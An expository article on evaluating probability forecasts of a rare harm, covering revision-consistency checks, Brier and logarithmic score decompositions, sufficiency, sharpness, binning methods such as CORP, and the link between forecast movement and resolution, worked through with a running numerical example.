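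Tests that do use outcomes can also favour the less informed forecaster. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compared three models that forecast the value at risk of a stock-index future one day ahead, from 2008 to the start of 2022. The HAR model uses price movements within each day, which gives it the richest information. GARCH is a standard model of changing volatility. Historical simulation simply takes the relevant quantile of the past 250 trading days. The test in the table compares forecasts with outcomes to detect miscalibration, and a small p-value counts against the model:

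| Model | p-value of the calibration test | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.003 | 4.018 |
| GARCH | 0.006 | 4.089 |
| Historical simulation | 0.321 | 5.114 |

Historical simulation has by far the worst score but is the only model that passes. HAR's advantage is statistically significant over historical simulation but not over GARCH. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking rules built on calibration tests could lead regulators to reject the best model and accept one that reacts slowly to a crisis. An evaluator who rejected the slow forecaster and kept the constant one would make the same mistake.

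### Losing the sign, or overreacting to it

A forgetful forecaster reads the sign at stage 1 and updates correctly, estimating 21% if the sign appears and 1% if it does not. Before stage 2 it loses the record, including its own earlier estimate, and goes back to 2% in every run.

Each of its estimates is calibrated. Of the 500 runs that it puts at 21%, 105 end in harm, and of the 10,000 that it later puts at 2%, 200 do. At both stages it states the correct probability given what it then knows. But the second revision is −19 points in runs with the sign and +1 point in the others, so the slope is

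(−19 − 1) / (21 − 1) = −20 / 20 = −1

Anyone who sees the 21% can predict the drop. The proof fails here because the information sets are not nested. At stage 2 the forecaster no longer distinguishes two groups of runs that it could tell apart at stage 1. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, prove in general that estimates can be correct given each information set and still drift predictably if the sets are not nested. The consistency check does better here than a calibration test, which would find nothing wrong at any stage.

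An evaluator who has only the revisions may mistake this forgetting for overreaction. Suppose a forecaster responds to the sign one and a half times as strongly as it should (k = 1.5), going to 30.5% or 0.5% at stage 1, and then corrects itself to 21% or 1% at stage 2. The slope is (1 − 1.5)/1.5, or about −0.33. According to Chang, de Bruijn and colleagues (2013), economists widely interpret a negative correlation between successive revisions as overreaction and a positive one as smoothing. The forgetful forecaster also has a negative slope, but its first response was right and its second estimate discarded useful information, so telling it to react less strongly would make its forecasts worse.

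Random error can produce the same pattern. In the Bank of England survey, Boero and her colleagues found a strong negative correlation between successive revisions when they pooled the individual forecasters. When they averaged the forecasts across the survey, the correlation was smaller and no longer statistically significant for inflation. They attribute the negative correlation to errors peculiar to each forecaster, which tend to cancel in the average. For individual forecasters, they therefore tested whether each revision was correlated with the revision two before it, because such errors would not affect that correlation. This test requires at least three revisions, so it can't be used in the running example, which has only two.

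The check can also fail to detect that a forecaster has forgotten its evidence. A forecaster that loses the logs but remembers its last estimate will pass if it uses that estimate correctly, even if it no longer knows why it said 21%. In the running example nothing is lost, because the estimate reflects everything that could be learned about the harm from the sign.

In other cases the risk estimate alone is not enough. Suppose a machine runs on one of two settings, each in half of all runs, and then receives one of two spare parts at random. Harm follows in 4% of runs where the part does not match the setting and never where it does. Knowing only the setting or only the part leaves the estimate at 2%. A forecaster who forgets the setting before the part arrives will therefore say 2% throughout, and will pass the consistency check because neither learning the setting nor forgetting it changed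 the estimate.

### Why permanent ignorance leaves no trace before the outcome

When the outcome becomes known, the forecast can go to its final value of 0 or 1. Bakhshi and his colleagues use this to write a forecast's error as the sum of all its future revisions. From stage 1 of the running example, that gives

Y − p₁ = (p₂ − p₁) + (Y − p₂)

Averaged over the 500 runs with the warning sign, the left-hand side is 21% minus the forecaster's average stage 1 estimate. This is the error that remains in those runs at stage 1, and the right-hand side shows when the forecaster corrects it. All the figures after the first column of estimates are in percentage points:

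| Forecaster | Average stage 1 estimate in runs with the sign | Remaining error | Corrected at stage 2 | Corrected only by the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 21% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | 11.5% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Waits until stage 2 | 2% | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Overreacts, then corrects | 30.5% | −9.5 | −9.5 | 0 |
| Forgetful | 21% | 0 | −19 | 19 |
| Coarse | 5% | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Constant | 2% | 19 | 0 | 19 |
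| Coin-flip | 2% | 19 | 0 | 19 |

Before the outcome, an evaluator who knows about the sign can fill in only the stage 2 column. That column shows delay, overreaction and forgetting. It is zero for the informed forecaster, who has nothing left to correct, but also for the coarse, constant and coin-flip forecasters, who will never correct anything themselves.

The fund managers' inflation forecasts may be a real example of errors that persisted through revisions. Bakhshi and his colleagues studied monthly forecasts for seven dates between 1994 and 2000, averaged over about 70 managers. The forecasts were systematically too high for six of the seven dates, but the researchers found no significant inefficiency in the revisions when they used their most reliable tests. Seven dates is a small sample, and they point out that one late shock can put every forecast for a given date on the same side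 of the outcome.

An ignored warning sign can still show up in a forecaster's revisions before the deadline if the forecaster later notices something else that depends on the harm. Suppose we change the running example so that half of the runs that will end in harm show early damage at stage 2, and the coarse forecaster sees it. Among the flagged runs, its estimate rises from 5% to 100% in the 2.5% that show damage and falls to about 2.6% in the rest. These revisions average zero, so the forecaster's slope is still zero. But damage is more common in runs with the warning sign, so their average estimate rises from 5% to about 12.8%. Roughly 7.8 of the 16 points therefore appear before the outcome, and a regression on the sign would detect them.

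This forecaster passes the test for weak efficiency but fails the test for strong efficiency. The failure is detectable only if the evaluator thinks to test the right warning sign and the forecaster responds to the damage. The constant forecaster would stay at 2% in the damaged runs too, so the same regression would detect no failure.

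## What do proper scores measure that consistency checks leave out?

Once the outcomes are known, an evaluator can score the forecasts. A scoring rule assigns each forecast a penalty based on the stated probability and the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by stating the true probability. The Brier score, the best-known example, is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome Y, averaged over all runs. A forecast of 21% receives a penalty of 0.0441 if the run ends safely and 0.6241 if it ends in harm.

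### Three parts of the Brier score

Take all the runs that received the same forecast p, and let h be the share of them that ended in harm. Y is either 0 or 1, so Y² equals Y, and the average penalty in this group is

average of (p − Y)² = p² − 2ph + h = (p − h)² + h(1 − h)

The forecaster controls only the first part, which is smallest when p equals h, so the score is proper. Averaging over all runs gives a formula with two terms. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, credits it to the meteorologist Sanders, who published it in 1963. Ten years later Murphy split the second term again in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), and concluded from a comparison on two sets of forecasts that his version had certain advantages over the original. His step uses the fact that h, averaged over all runs, equals the base rate b:

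average of h(1 − h) = b(1 − b) − average of (h − b)²

Putting the two steps together gives

Brier score = average of (p − h)² − average of (h − b)² + b(1 − b)

or, in words, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Despite its name, the reliability term is a penalty, and it is zero for a calibrated forecaster. Resolution grows as the harm rates in the forecaster's groups move away from the base rate, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty is the score of someone who always states the base rate, which here is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196.

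At stage 1, the five forecasters score as follows:

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 | passes |
| Coarse | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0193 | passes |
| Informed | 0 | 0.0019 | 0.0177 | passes |
| Slow | 0.000475 | 0.0019 | 0.018175 | fails |
| Coin-flip | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0197 | passes |

The only forecaster that fails the consistency check has the second-best score. Its caution worsens its score by 0.000475, but separating the same two groups of runs as the informed forecaster improves it by four times as much.

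The slow forecaster goes exactly half the way, but this result holds for a wide range of other shares. If a forecaster makes a share k of the full movement at stage 1, its reliability term is (1 − k)² × 0.0019, so it beats the constant forecaster when k is between 0 and 2, and the coarse one when k is between about 0.08 and 1.92. A forecaster that makes only 9% of the movement forecasts 3.71% or 1.91%. The slope of its revisions is about 10, a far worse failure than the slow forecaster's slope of 1, but it still scores slightly better than the coarse forecaster.

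The score also detects the forgetful forecaster, which stays calibrated throughout. When the forecaster loses the sign, its resolution falls from 0.0019 to zero, and its score worsens from 0.0177 to 0.0196.

The differences look tiny because the harm is rare. Pohle suggests dividing resolution by uncertainty, which gives a number between 0 and 1, like the share of variance that a regression explains. Someone who knew every outcome in advance would score 1. The informed forecaster resolves 9.7% of the uncertainty and the coarse one 1.5%.

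A low figure can have several causes, and the figure alone does not distinguish them. Pohle points out that the forecaster may have ignored information it had, the forecaster may never have received the information, or the outcome may be unpredictable. An operator would respond to the first by changing the forecaster, to the second by adding sensors, and to the third by accepting the risk.

### The same split for any proper score

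The Brier score is one of many strictly proper scores, meaning scores whose expected penalty is lowest only when the forecaster states the true probability. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) derived the same three terms for all of them, extending DeGroot and Fienberg's 1982 result from events with two outcomes to events with any finite number.

Let s(p, q) be the expected penalty for stating p when the true probability is q. Define

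e(q) = s(q, q)

d(p, q) = s(p, q) − s(q, q)

The first is the penalty that remains even for a forecaster who states the truth, and the second is the extra penalty for stating p instead. Within a group of runs, the average penalty is s(p, h) = e(h) + d(p, h). The penalty for stating the base rate, s(b, h), is a straight-line function of h, so its average over all runs is s(b, b) = e(b). The average of e(h) is therefore e(b) minus the average of d(b, h), and

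expected score = average of d(p, h) − average of d(b, h) + e(b)

For the Brier score, d(p, q) is (p − q)² and e(q) is q(1 − q), which gives Murphy's formula again. For the logarithmic score, the penalty is −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Here e(q) is the entropy of information theory and d(p, q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With natural logarithms, the uncertainty term is 0.09804 and the results are:

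| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.09804 |
| Coarse | 0 | 0.00641 | 0.09163 |
| Informed | 0 | 0.01914 | 0.07890 |
| Slow | 0.00275 | 0.01914 | 0.08165 |
| Coin-flip | 0.00293 | 0 | 0.10097 |

The ranking is the same as before, but the order of the reliability terms, which measure miscalibration, has reversed. The slow forecaster's term is almost five times the coin-flip forecaster's under the Brier score and slightly smaller under the logarithmic score. How miscalibrated a forecaster is therefore depends on the choice of score. The logarithmic score gives a heavier penalty for assigning a low probability to something that then happens, and the coin-flip forecaster assigned 1% to 100 runs that ended in harm. Had it assigned 0% to any of them, its penalty would have been infinite.

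Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gets the reliability and resolution terms without the algebra by comparing the scores of three forecasts: the one issued, the same one recalibrated to the observed rates, and the base rate. For the slow forecaster, the Brier scores are 0.018175, 0.0177 and 0.0196. Its reliability term is the first score minus the second, and its resolution is the third minus the second.

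### What the difference is worth to an operator

The operator who halts every run with an estimate of 10% or more acts as if a harm is ten times as bad as a halt. Suppose a halt is a loss of 1 unit and always prevents the harm, and an unprevented harm is a loss of 10. With the constant or coarse forecaster, she halts nothing and loses 2,000 units. With the informed forecaster, she loses 500 units from her 500 halts and 950 from the 95 harms they do not prevent, a total of 1,450. Her total with the slow forecaster is also 1,450.

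Other operators have other costs, and their thresholds move accordingly:

| Cost of a harm | Halt at | Constant | Coarse | Informed | Slow | Coin-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 6 | 16.7% | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,070 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 10% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,450 | 1,450 | 2,000 |
| 25 | 4% | 5,000 | 4,375 | 2,875 | 2,875 | 5,000 |
| 80 | 1.25% | 10,000 | 8,500 | 8,100 | 10,000 | 13,000 |

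Miscalibration hurts the operator when her threshold for halting a run lies between the forecast and the calibrated probability. With a threshold of 16.7%, the slow forecaster's 11.5% forecast is too low to make her halt the signed runs. With a threshold of 1.25%, its 1.5% forecast is too high, so she halts every run and would do better with the coarse forecaster.

Each row of the table is in effect a crude scoring rule. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, note that every proper score is a mixture of such elementary rules, so choosing a score means choosing how much weight to give each threshold. The 50% row corresponds to the ordinary error rate, the share of runs in which the forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. It is 2% for all five forecasters because none of them ever forecasts above 21%. The error rate is proper but not strictly proper,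 and for a rare harm it can miss every important difference between forecasters.

Calibration does let the operator trust the total she expects to pay. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, proves that if forecasts are calibrated on every set of cases with the same stakes, the sum of the expected utilities equals the utility actually received. He adds that you can learn from calibration how many events will occur, but not which ones. With the constant forecaster, our operator expects to pay 2,000 and does. With the slow forecaster, she expects to pay 1,925 (500 for the halts and 1,425 for harms in the remaining 9,500 runs) but pays 1,450. The slow forecaster's miscalibration makes her overestimate her total, but she still pays 550 less than with the constant forecaster.

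### Miscalibration can be repaired by relabelling

Given enough outcomes, anyone can correct the slow forecaster with a table that converts 11.5% to 21% and 1.5% to 1%. The forecaster's stage 1 score then improves to 0.0177. The correction also removes the inconsistency, because the estimates no longer change at stage 2.

Relabelling the coin-flip forecaster turns both 3% and 1% into 2%, so it becomes the constant forecaster and stays that way. The coarse forecaster's forecasts need no correction. A conversion table gives every run with the same old forecast the same new one, so it can merge groups of runs but never split them. Adding random numbers to the coarse forecaster's forecasts could split its groups, but the new groups would have the same harm rates as the old ones. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can always make forecasts reliable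 in principle, but cannot improve their resolution.

Forecasts that score very badly can still be repairable. Pohle considers an outcome that is the sum of two independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, where a forecaster can observe the first. Always forecasting 0 gives a mean squared error of 2, and forecasting the observed number gives 1. A forecaster who always reports the observed number with the wrong sign has an error of 5, which is an uncertainty of 2, minus a resolution of 1, plus a miscalibration of 4. Reversing the sign of these forecasts removes the miscalibration and reduces the error to 1.

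Noise has a similar effect. If the forecaster sees the first number plus an error of variance 2 and reports it unchanged, the mean squared error is 3, which is worse than always saying 0. If it divides what it sees by three, the error falls to about 1.67, which is better than always saying 0, so the noisy observation was informative in both cases.

In practice the conversion table is harder to obtain. Pohle warns that it requires exact knowledge of the forecaster's systematic mistakes, that probably few forecasters have tracked theirs, and that the world may change in the meantime. It also requires outcomes, which the evaluator does not yet have when running a consistency check. If the slow forecaster were told only that its revisions are predictable, it could pass the check by freezing its estimates at 11.5% and 1.5%, but its stage 2 score would worsen from 0.0177 to 0.018175.

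### When is one forecaster better informed than another?

Comparing information sets works when one contains the other. But the informed forecaster doesn't use the flag, so it is not obvious that it has more information than the coarse one. DeGroot and Fienberg dealt with this using sufficiency. One forecaster is sufficient for another if it could add randomness to its own forecasts and produce forecasts with the same record against the outcomes as the other's.

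The informed forecaster can imitate the coarse one. It flags all 500 runs with the warning sign and a random 2,000 of the other 9,500. The expected number of harms among these 2,500 runs is 105 + 20 = 125, or 5%, and the expected rate among the remaining 7,500 is 1%. The flagged runs differ from the coarse forecaster's, but the statistics are identical. The coarse forecaster can't imitate the informed one, because adding randomness can't turn its 5% group into one where 21% of runs end in harm.

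Bröcker writes the condition as

h₂ = E[h₁ | forecast 2]

where h₁ and h₂ are the harm rates given each forecaster's statement. The less informed forecaster's harm rate is the average of the better informed one's. If both are calibrated, the condition applies to the forecasts themselves, and the first is then at least as refined as the second. From this he derives

resolution₂ = resolution₁ − average of d(h₂, h₁)

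Since d is never negative, a sufficient forecaster has at least as much resolution under every proper score. In the example, the average of d is 0.05 × (5% − 21%)² + 0.2 × (5% − 1%)² = 0.0016, which is the difference between 0.0019 and 0.0003.

This notion of sufficiency comes from the statistician David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments in the early 1950s. He proved that one experiment is sufficient for another exactly when every decision-maker, whatever her costs, can do at least as well with the first as with the second. Consistent with this result, the informed forecaster's cost is no higher than the coarse one's in every row of the table of costs.

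The slow forecaster is also sufficient for the coarse one, since it separates the same groups as the informed forecaster. Yet at a threshold of 1.25%, relying on it led to greater losses than relying on the coarse one. Blackwell's guarantee assumes that the decision-maker knows how often harm follows each forecast, and an operator who takes a forecast of 1.5% at face value doesn't know this. Bröcker therefore says that nothing general can be known about how a score will rank unreliable forecasters, even if one is sufficient for the other.

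Many pairs of forecasters are not ranked at all. Suppose engineers add an inspection to the example. It clears 7,500 runs, none of which ends in harm, and the other 2,500 contain all 200 harms, a rate of 8%. A calibrated forecaster who sees only the inspection says 0% or 8%. It cannot imitate the informed forecaster's 21% group, and the informed forecaster cannot imitate a group with no harm in it. Which of them is better depends on the question:

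| Measure (lower is better) | Informed | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0177 | 0.0184 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.0789 | 0.0697 |
| Operator's cost if a harm costs 10 | 1,450 | 2,000 |
| Operator's cost if a harm costs 25 | 2,875 | 2,500 |

Bröcker thought it plausible that the ranking of such forecasters would depend on the scoring rule, and here it does. One forecaster is good at finding dangerous runs and the other at ruling them out, so an operator would want both.

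### Sharpness is not resolution

An evaluator who has no outcomes yet might instead measure how bold the forecasts are, which statisticians call sharpness. A forecast is sharper the more it concentrates its probability, so 1% is sharper than 20%, and 0% or 100% is as sharp as possible. According to Pohle, Sanders used "sharpness" for the average of h(1 − h), which depends on the outcomes, and Gneiting and colleagues gave the term its narrower meaning in 2007. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2012) distinguishes sharpness, which is a property of the forecasts only, from resolution, which also depends on the outcomes.

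A simple measure of sharpness is the average of p(1 − p), where lower means sharper. It is also the Brier score that the forecaster would expect if all its forecasts were right. The table includes the bold forecaster, which puts 200 randomly chosen runs at 100% and the rest at 0%:

| Forecaster | Average of p(1 − p) | Actual Brier score | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 0 |
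| Coarse | 0.0193 | 0.0193 | 0.0003 |
| Informed | 0.0177 | 0.0177 | 0.0019 |
| Slow | 0.019125 | 0.018175 | 0.0019 |
| Coin-flip | 0.0195 | 0.0197 | 0 |
| Bold | 0 | 0.0392 | 0 |

For the three calibrated forecasters, the first two columns agree, and subtracting either from 0.0196 gives the resolution. For the others, sharpness is misleading. The bold forecaster passes the consistency check and is as sharp as a forecaster can be, but its Brier score is twice as bad as the base rate's. The slow forecaster is better than its sharpness suggests. The spread of the forecasts, another way of expressing sharpness here, also equals their accumulated movement since stage 0, which the next section covers.

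Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that good forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Tsyplakov later proved this for forecasts that match the observed frequencies at every stated value. But the principle does not cover the choice between a calibrated constant and a noisy, slightly miscalibrated signal, a choice Pohle thinks forecasters often face. He replaces it with a broader principle that follows directly from the decomposition, which is to minimise the expected score by jointly reducing miscalibration and increasing resolution. A forecaster can then accept some miscalibration in exchange for a larger gain in resolution, as the slow forecaster does.

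Machete argues for measuring sharpness by entropy instead of variance, because two distributions with equal variance can have different entropies. The informed forecaster is sharper than the inspection by average variance, p(1 − p), but less sharp by average entropy.

### Estimating the terms from real forecasts

In the examples so far, every forecaster has used only two or three different numbers, and the counts have been true long-run rates. Real forecasters state values such as 1.37% and 1.42%, and evaluators have a limited sample.

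If the constant forecaster adds a tiny random amount to its 2%, so that no two of its 10,000 forecasts are equal, each group contains a single run, where h is either 0 or 1. Murphy's formula then gives a resolution of 0.0196, the same as for someone who knew every outcome in advance, and a reliability penalty of 0.0196 that cancels it. The division into resolution and reliability is therefore meaningless, although the total score is still correct.

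The traditional remedy is to sort the forecasts into bins and treat each bin as a group. With ten bins of equal width, the coarse forecaster's 5% and 1% fall into the same bin, so its measured resolution drops to zero. Many narrow bins can make resolution look too high. For forecasts unrelated to the harm, chance differences between K bins create an average apparent resolution of (K − 1)/n × 0.0196, where n is the number of runs. If the noisy constant forecaster's 10,000 runs are split into 1,000 bins of ten, this average is about 0.00196, slightly more than the informed forecaster's true resolution.

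*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) describes this bias generally. The observed terms overstate how good a score recalibration could achieve, so the paper recommends better estimators for the Brier and logarithmic scores. The bias shrinks as n grows, but when a harm is rare, even a large sample contains few harmful runs.

Dimitriadis and colleagues show that a plot of observed frequencies against forecasts can change greatly with the number of bins. They plotted 86 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, from the summer of 2016, using 9, 10 and 11 bins. For one forecasting method, the three plots looked drastically different.

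Their alternative, CORP, determines the bins from the data. It assumes only that the true event rate never falls as the forecast rises. The algorithm sorts the cases by forecast and starts with each case as its own group. Whenever a group has a higher event rate than the next group, it merges the two and uses their combined rate, repeating this until the rates never fall. Suppose five runs, sorted by forecast, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The second run's rate of 1 is higher than the third's 0, so they merge at one half. This is still higher than the fourth run's 0, so all three merge at one third. The final rates are 0 for the first run, one third for the next three, and 1 for the last.

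These rates serve as the recalibrated forecasts in Siegert's comparison of three scores. The resulting terms add up exactly and are never negative, and they match Murphy's when the observed rates already rise with the forecasts. For the rain forecasts, where the uncertainty term was 0.244, the method gave:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
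| European ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
| Extended climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| Statistically corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
| Logistic regression | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.188 |

Dimitriadis and colleagues call resolution "discrimination". The last column, uncertainty minus discrimination, is the score each method would have had after recalibration. The ensemble, a set of 52 weather simulations from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, scored worse than a forecast that only stated how often it rained, yet it discriminated better than two of the methods that beat it. Recalibration would have moved it from last place to second, though the last column is probably optimistic because the recalibration used the same 86 days as the scoring.

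Under CORP's assumption, a forecaster who gets everything backwards, like the one in Pohle's example, would receive no credit for discrimination, because the algorithm would merge all the forecaster's groups into one. Most practitioners would probably accept this limitation, since they tend to dismiss falling rates as accidents of the sample.

Pohle instead uses kernel regression, which estimates the average outcome near each forecast value. He applied it to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and found no sign of miscalibration in its average forecasts of inflation and growth. Forecasts for the next quarter were much less accurate than forecasts for the current one, and he traced the drop to lost resolution. Testing only calibration would not have revealed this difference.

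None of these methods tests whether a difference in resolution is larger than chance would produce. Dimitriadis and Puke present the first large-sample tests that do. They recalibrate by linear regression of the outcomes on the forecasts, because the more flexible isotonic regression used in CORP tends to overfit and can bias the estimates of miscalibration and discrimination. With linear regression, these estimates follow a normal distribution in large samples, provided the true miscalibration and discrimination are both above zero. The constant forecaster doesn't meet this condition because its true discrimination is zero. The tests adjust their p-values to allow for such cases, which can make the tests conservative.

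The tests can find differences that a comparison of total scores misses. Dimitriadis and Puke compared professional forecasts of US inflation with those of consumers in the Michigan survey. The professionals' average scores were better, but usually not significantly. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, but the professionals were significantly better at discrimination.

The decomposition also explains the bank-risk result from the previous section, where historical simulation was the only method to pass the calibration test yet had the worst score. Its miscalibration was 0.077, compared with 0.270 for the model that used price movements within the day, but its discrimination was 0.543, compared with 1.831.

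## How is the movement of a forecast related to its resolution?

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecast over time. If a forecaster is calibrated and its estimates form a martingale that starts at the base rate, movement equals resolution on average. An evaluator needs outcomes to calculate resolution but only the forecasts to calculate movement, so they might hope to measure movement early and use it in place of resolution.

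### Why the two are equal

The distance between the estimate at stage t and the base rate b is the sum of all the revisions so far:

pₜ − b = (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₜ − pₜ₋₁)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each revision, plus products of different revisions. In a martingale these products average zero, because the expected later revision is zero whatever the earlier one was. That leaves

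Var(pₜ) = E[(p₁ − p₀)²] + E[(p₂ − p₁)²] + … + E[(pₜ − pₜ₋₁)²]

so the variance of the estimates equals the expected movement up to stage t. No outcome has entered the argument yet. If the forecaster is also calibrated, the harm rate h in each group equals the forecast p. Resolution, the average of (h − b)², then equals the average of (pₜ − b)², which is the variance.

The informed forecaster's probability rises by 19 percentage points in 5% of runs and falls by 1 point in the rest. Its mean squared revision is 0.05 × 0.19² + 0.95 × 0.01² = 0.0019, which equals its resolution in the previous section. The coarse forecaster makes smaller revisions, with a mean square of 0.0003. Both forecasters' revisions average zero, so both pass the check on the mean revision. That check does not constrain the size of the revisions, which reflects the information in a calibrated forecaster's forecasts.

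The outcome then adds a last revision, from the final estimate to 0 or 1. The average square of this revision is the Brier score. Foster and Stine show that the movement of a martingale that ends at the outcome must total b(1 − b) on average, which is 0.0196 here. This is the Brier decomposition again, with a reliability term of zero.

| Forecaster | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
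| Informed | 0.0019 | 0 | 0.0177 | 0.0196 |
| Waits until stage 2 | 0 | 0.0019 | 0.0177 | 0.0196 |
| Coarse | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.0193 | 0.0196 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |

All four forecasters pass and have identical totals, but their forecasts move at different times. An operator can halt a run only before the harm, so the movement in the outcome column comes too late to help her. If her last chance to halt a run is at stage 1, the forecaster whose forecast first moves at stage 2 is no more useful to her than the constant one.

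Foster and Stine plot the running total of squared revisions to see how fast information arrives. In one of their simulations, each value of a series is 0.8 times the previous value plus noise, and the forecast is the probability that the value in period 40 will be below a threshold. This probability hardly moves until about period 25. If the multiplier is 0.995 instead, early values matter almost as much as late ones, and the total grows almost evenly over time.

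They suggest using such plots to decide when to act. A shop that orders fashion goods early pays less for them. If its demand forecast barely moves until a month before the season, the shop learns little by waiting from six months ahead to one, and it loses the lower price. An operator with the constant forecaster is in the same position, since she will know no more at stage 1 than at stage 0.

### Movement and uncertainty

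The formula so far requires one starting estimate for all runs. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use a version that works from any starting estimate and between any two stages. They measure a forecaster's uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a forecast of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a single revision, a little algebra gives

(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² − [pₜ(1 − pₜ) − pₜ₊₁(1 − pₜ₊₁)] = (2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁)

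The left-hand side is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. The first factor on the right is known at stage t, and the second averages zero if the forecast is a martingale. Expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

In their example, a person watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the chance that both will land heads. Her estimate starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the estimate drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

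Other pairs of movement and uncertainty measures work too. If entropy measures the uncertainty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from each estimate to the next must measure the movement. No measure of uncertainty pairs with the sum of the absolute changes in this way, because a correct forecaster who moves in tiny steps can make that sum arbitrarily large.

Augenblick and Rabin report the ratio of average movement to average uncertainty reduction, which should be 1. In a simple model of repeated signals, they show that a forecaster who overreacts to each signal has a ratio above 1, and one who underreacts has a ratio below 1. They also simulated sets of 100 sequences with mild underreaction. Their test detected the underreaction in 63% of the sets, while a test for correlation between consecutive revisions detected it in 14%.

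The factor 2pₜ − 1 is zero at 50%, so the test can't detect a mistaken revision from there. A forecaster that always gives 50% has a starting uncertainty of 0.25 and a movement of exactly 0.25 whichever outcome occurs. It therefore passes even with the outcomes included, although only 2% of runs end in harm. A forecaster that always gives 0.001% fails, because its average movement is about 0.02 against a starting uncertainty of 0.00001, a ratio of about 2,000.

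At the low probabilities typical of a rare harm, the factor is close to −1, so the test nearly repeats the check on the mean revision. It still detects the slow forecaster, because the factor is −0.77 after a forecast of 11.5% and −0.97 after 1.5%, so the errors don't cancel as they would if the factors were equal.

### The test before the outcomes arrive

Before any outcome is known, the evaluator can compare movement only with the reduction in the uncertainty that the forecaster itself states. The last column shows what the evaluator would like to know but can't yet calculate:

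| Forecaster | Movement by stage 2 | Stated reduction | Ratio | Resolution at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 1 | 0.0019 |
| Coarse | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Slow | 0.00095 | 0.0019 | 0.5 | 0.0019 |
| Coin-flip | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 |
| Bold | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 1 | 0 |
| Forgetful | 0.0038 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

The slow forecaster reaches the informed forecaster's estimates in two equal steps, which together produce half the movement of one full step. If a forecaster makes a share k of the full revision at stage 1 and the rest at stage 2, the ratio is k² + (1 − k)², which is lowest when k is 0.5. The ratio is 2.5 for the overreacting forecaster (k = 1.5). For a forecaster that waits until stage 2 (k = 0), it is 1, the same as for the informed forecaster, so the test detects partial delay but not complete delay.

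The forgetful forecaster fails for the opposite reason. It moves twice but ends no more certain than it began. The coin-flip and bold forecasters pass because their stated uncertainty falls by exactly as much as they move. Before the outcomes are known, nothing shows that this drop in uncertainty is unjustified.

With the outcomes added, the coin-flip forecaster's total is 0.0198 instead of 0.0196. Augenblick and Rabin prove that random noise of variance σ² in an estimate adds 2σ² to the expected excess movement, because the estimate moves away from the correct value and then back. The coin's variance is 0.0001, which accounts for the extra 0.0002. The bold forecaster's total is 0.0588, three times what it should be.

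Movement varies widely between runs, so the test needs many of them. Because movement is never negative, a correct forecaster's movement can rarely be many times the expected amount. If the forecast starts at 50%, its movement can exceed 5 in at most 5% of runs, and Augenblick and Rabin lower that threshold from 5 to 2.69, then to about 2.07. There is no useful lower limit. Suppose a harm has a 2% chance of occurring and is equally likely to occur at any of 100 steps. In a run where it never occurs, the correct estimate falls gradually from 2% to zero, and its total movement is about 0.000004. Nearly all the movement happens in the 2% of runs that end in harm, so an evaluator with thirty safe runs might wrongly conclude that the forecast moves too little.

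For this reason, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their test only if the movement in the whole dataset adds up to at least 3, a rule of thumb they derived from simulations. The informed forecaster's movement before outcomes adds up to 3 in about 1,580 runs. The coarse forecaster's takes all 10,000 runs to reach 3, and the coin-flip forecaster's adds up to only 1 over those 10,000 runs.

### What the test found in people, an algorithm and a market

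Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to three datasets, with the final outcomes included. One came from volunteers who forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Another came from Fangraphs, a website that estimates each baseball team's chance of winning after every play. The third consisted of prices during sports matches on Betfair, a betting exchange.

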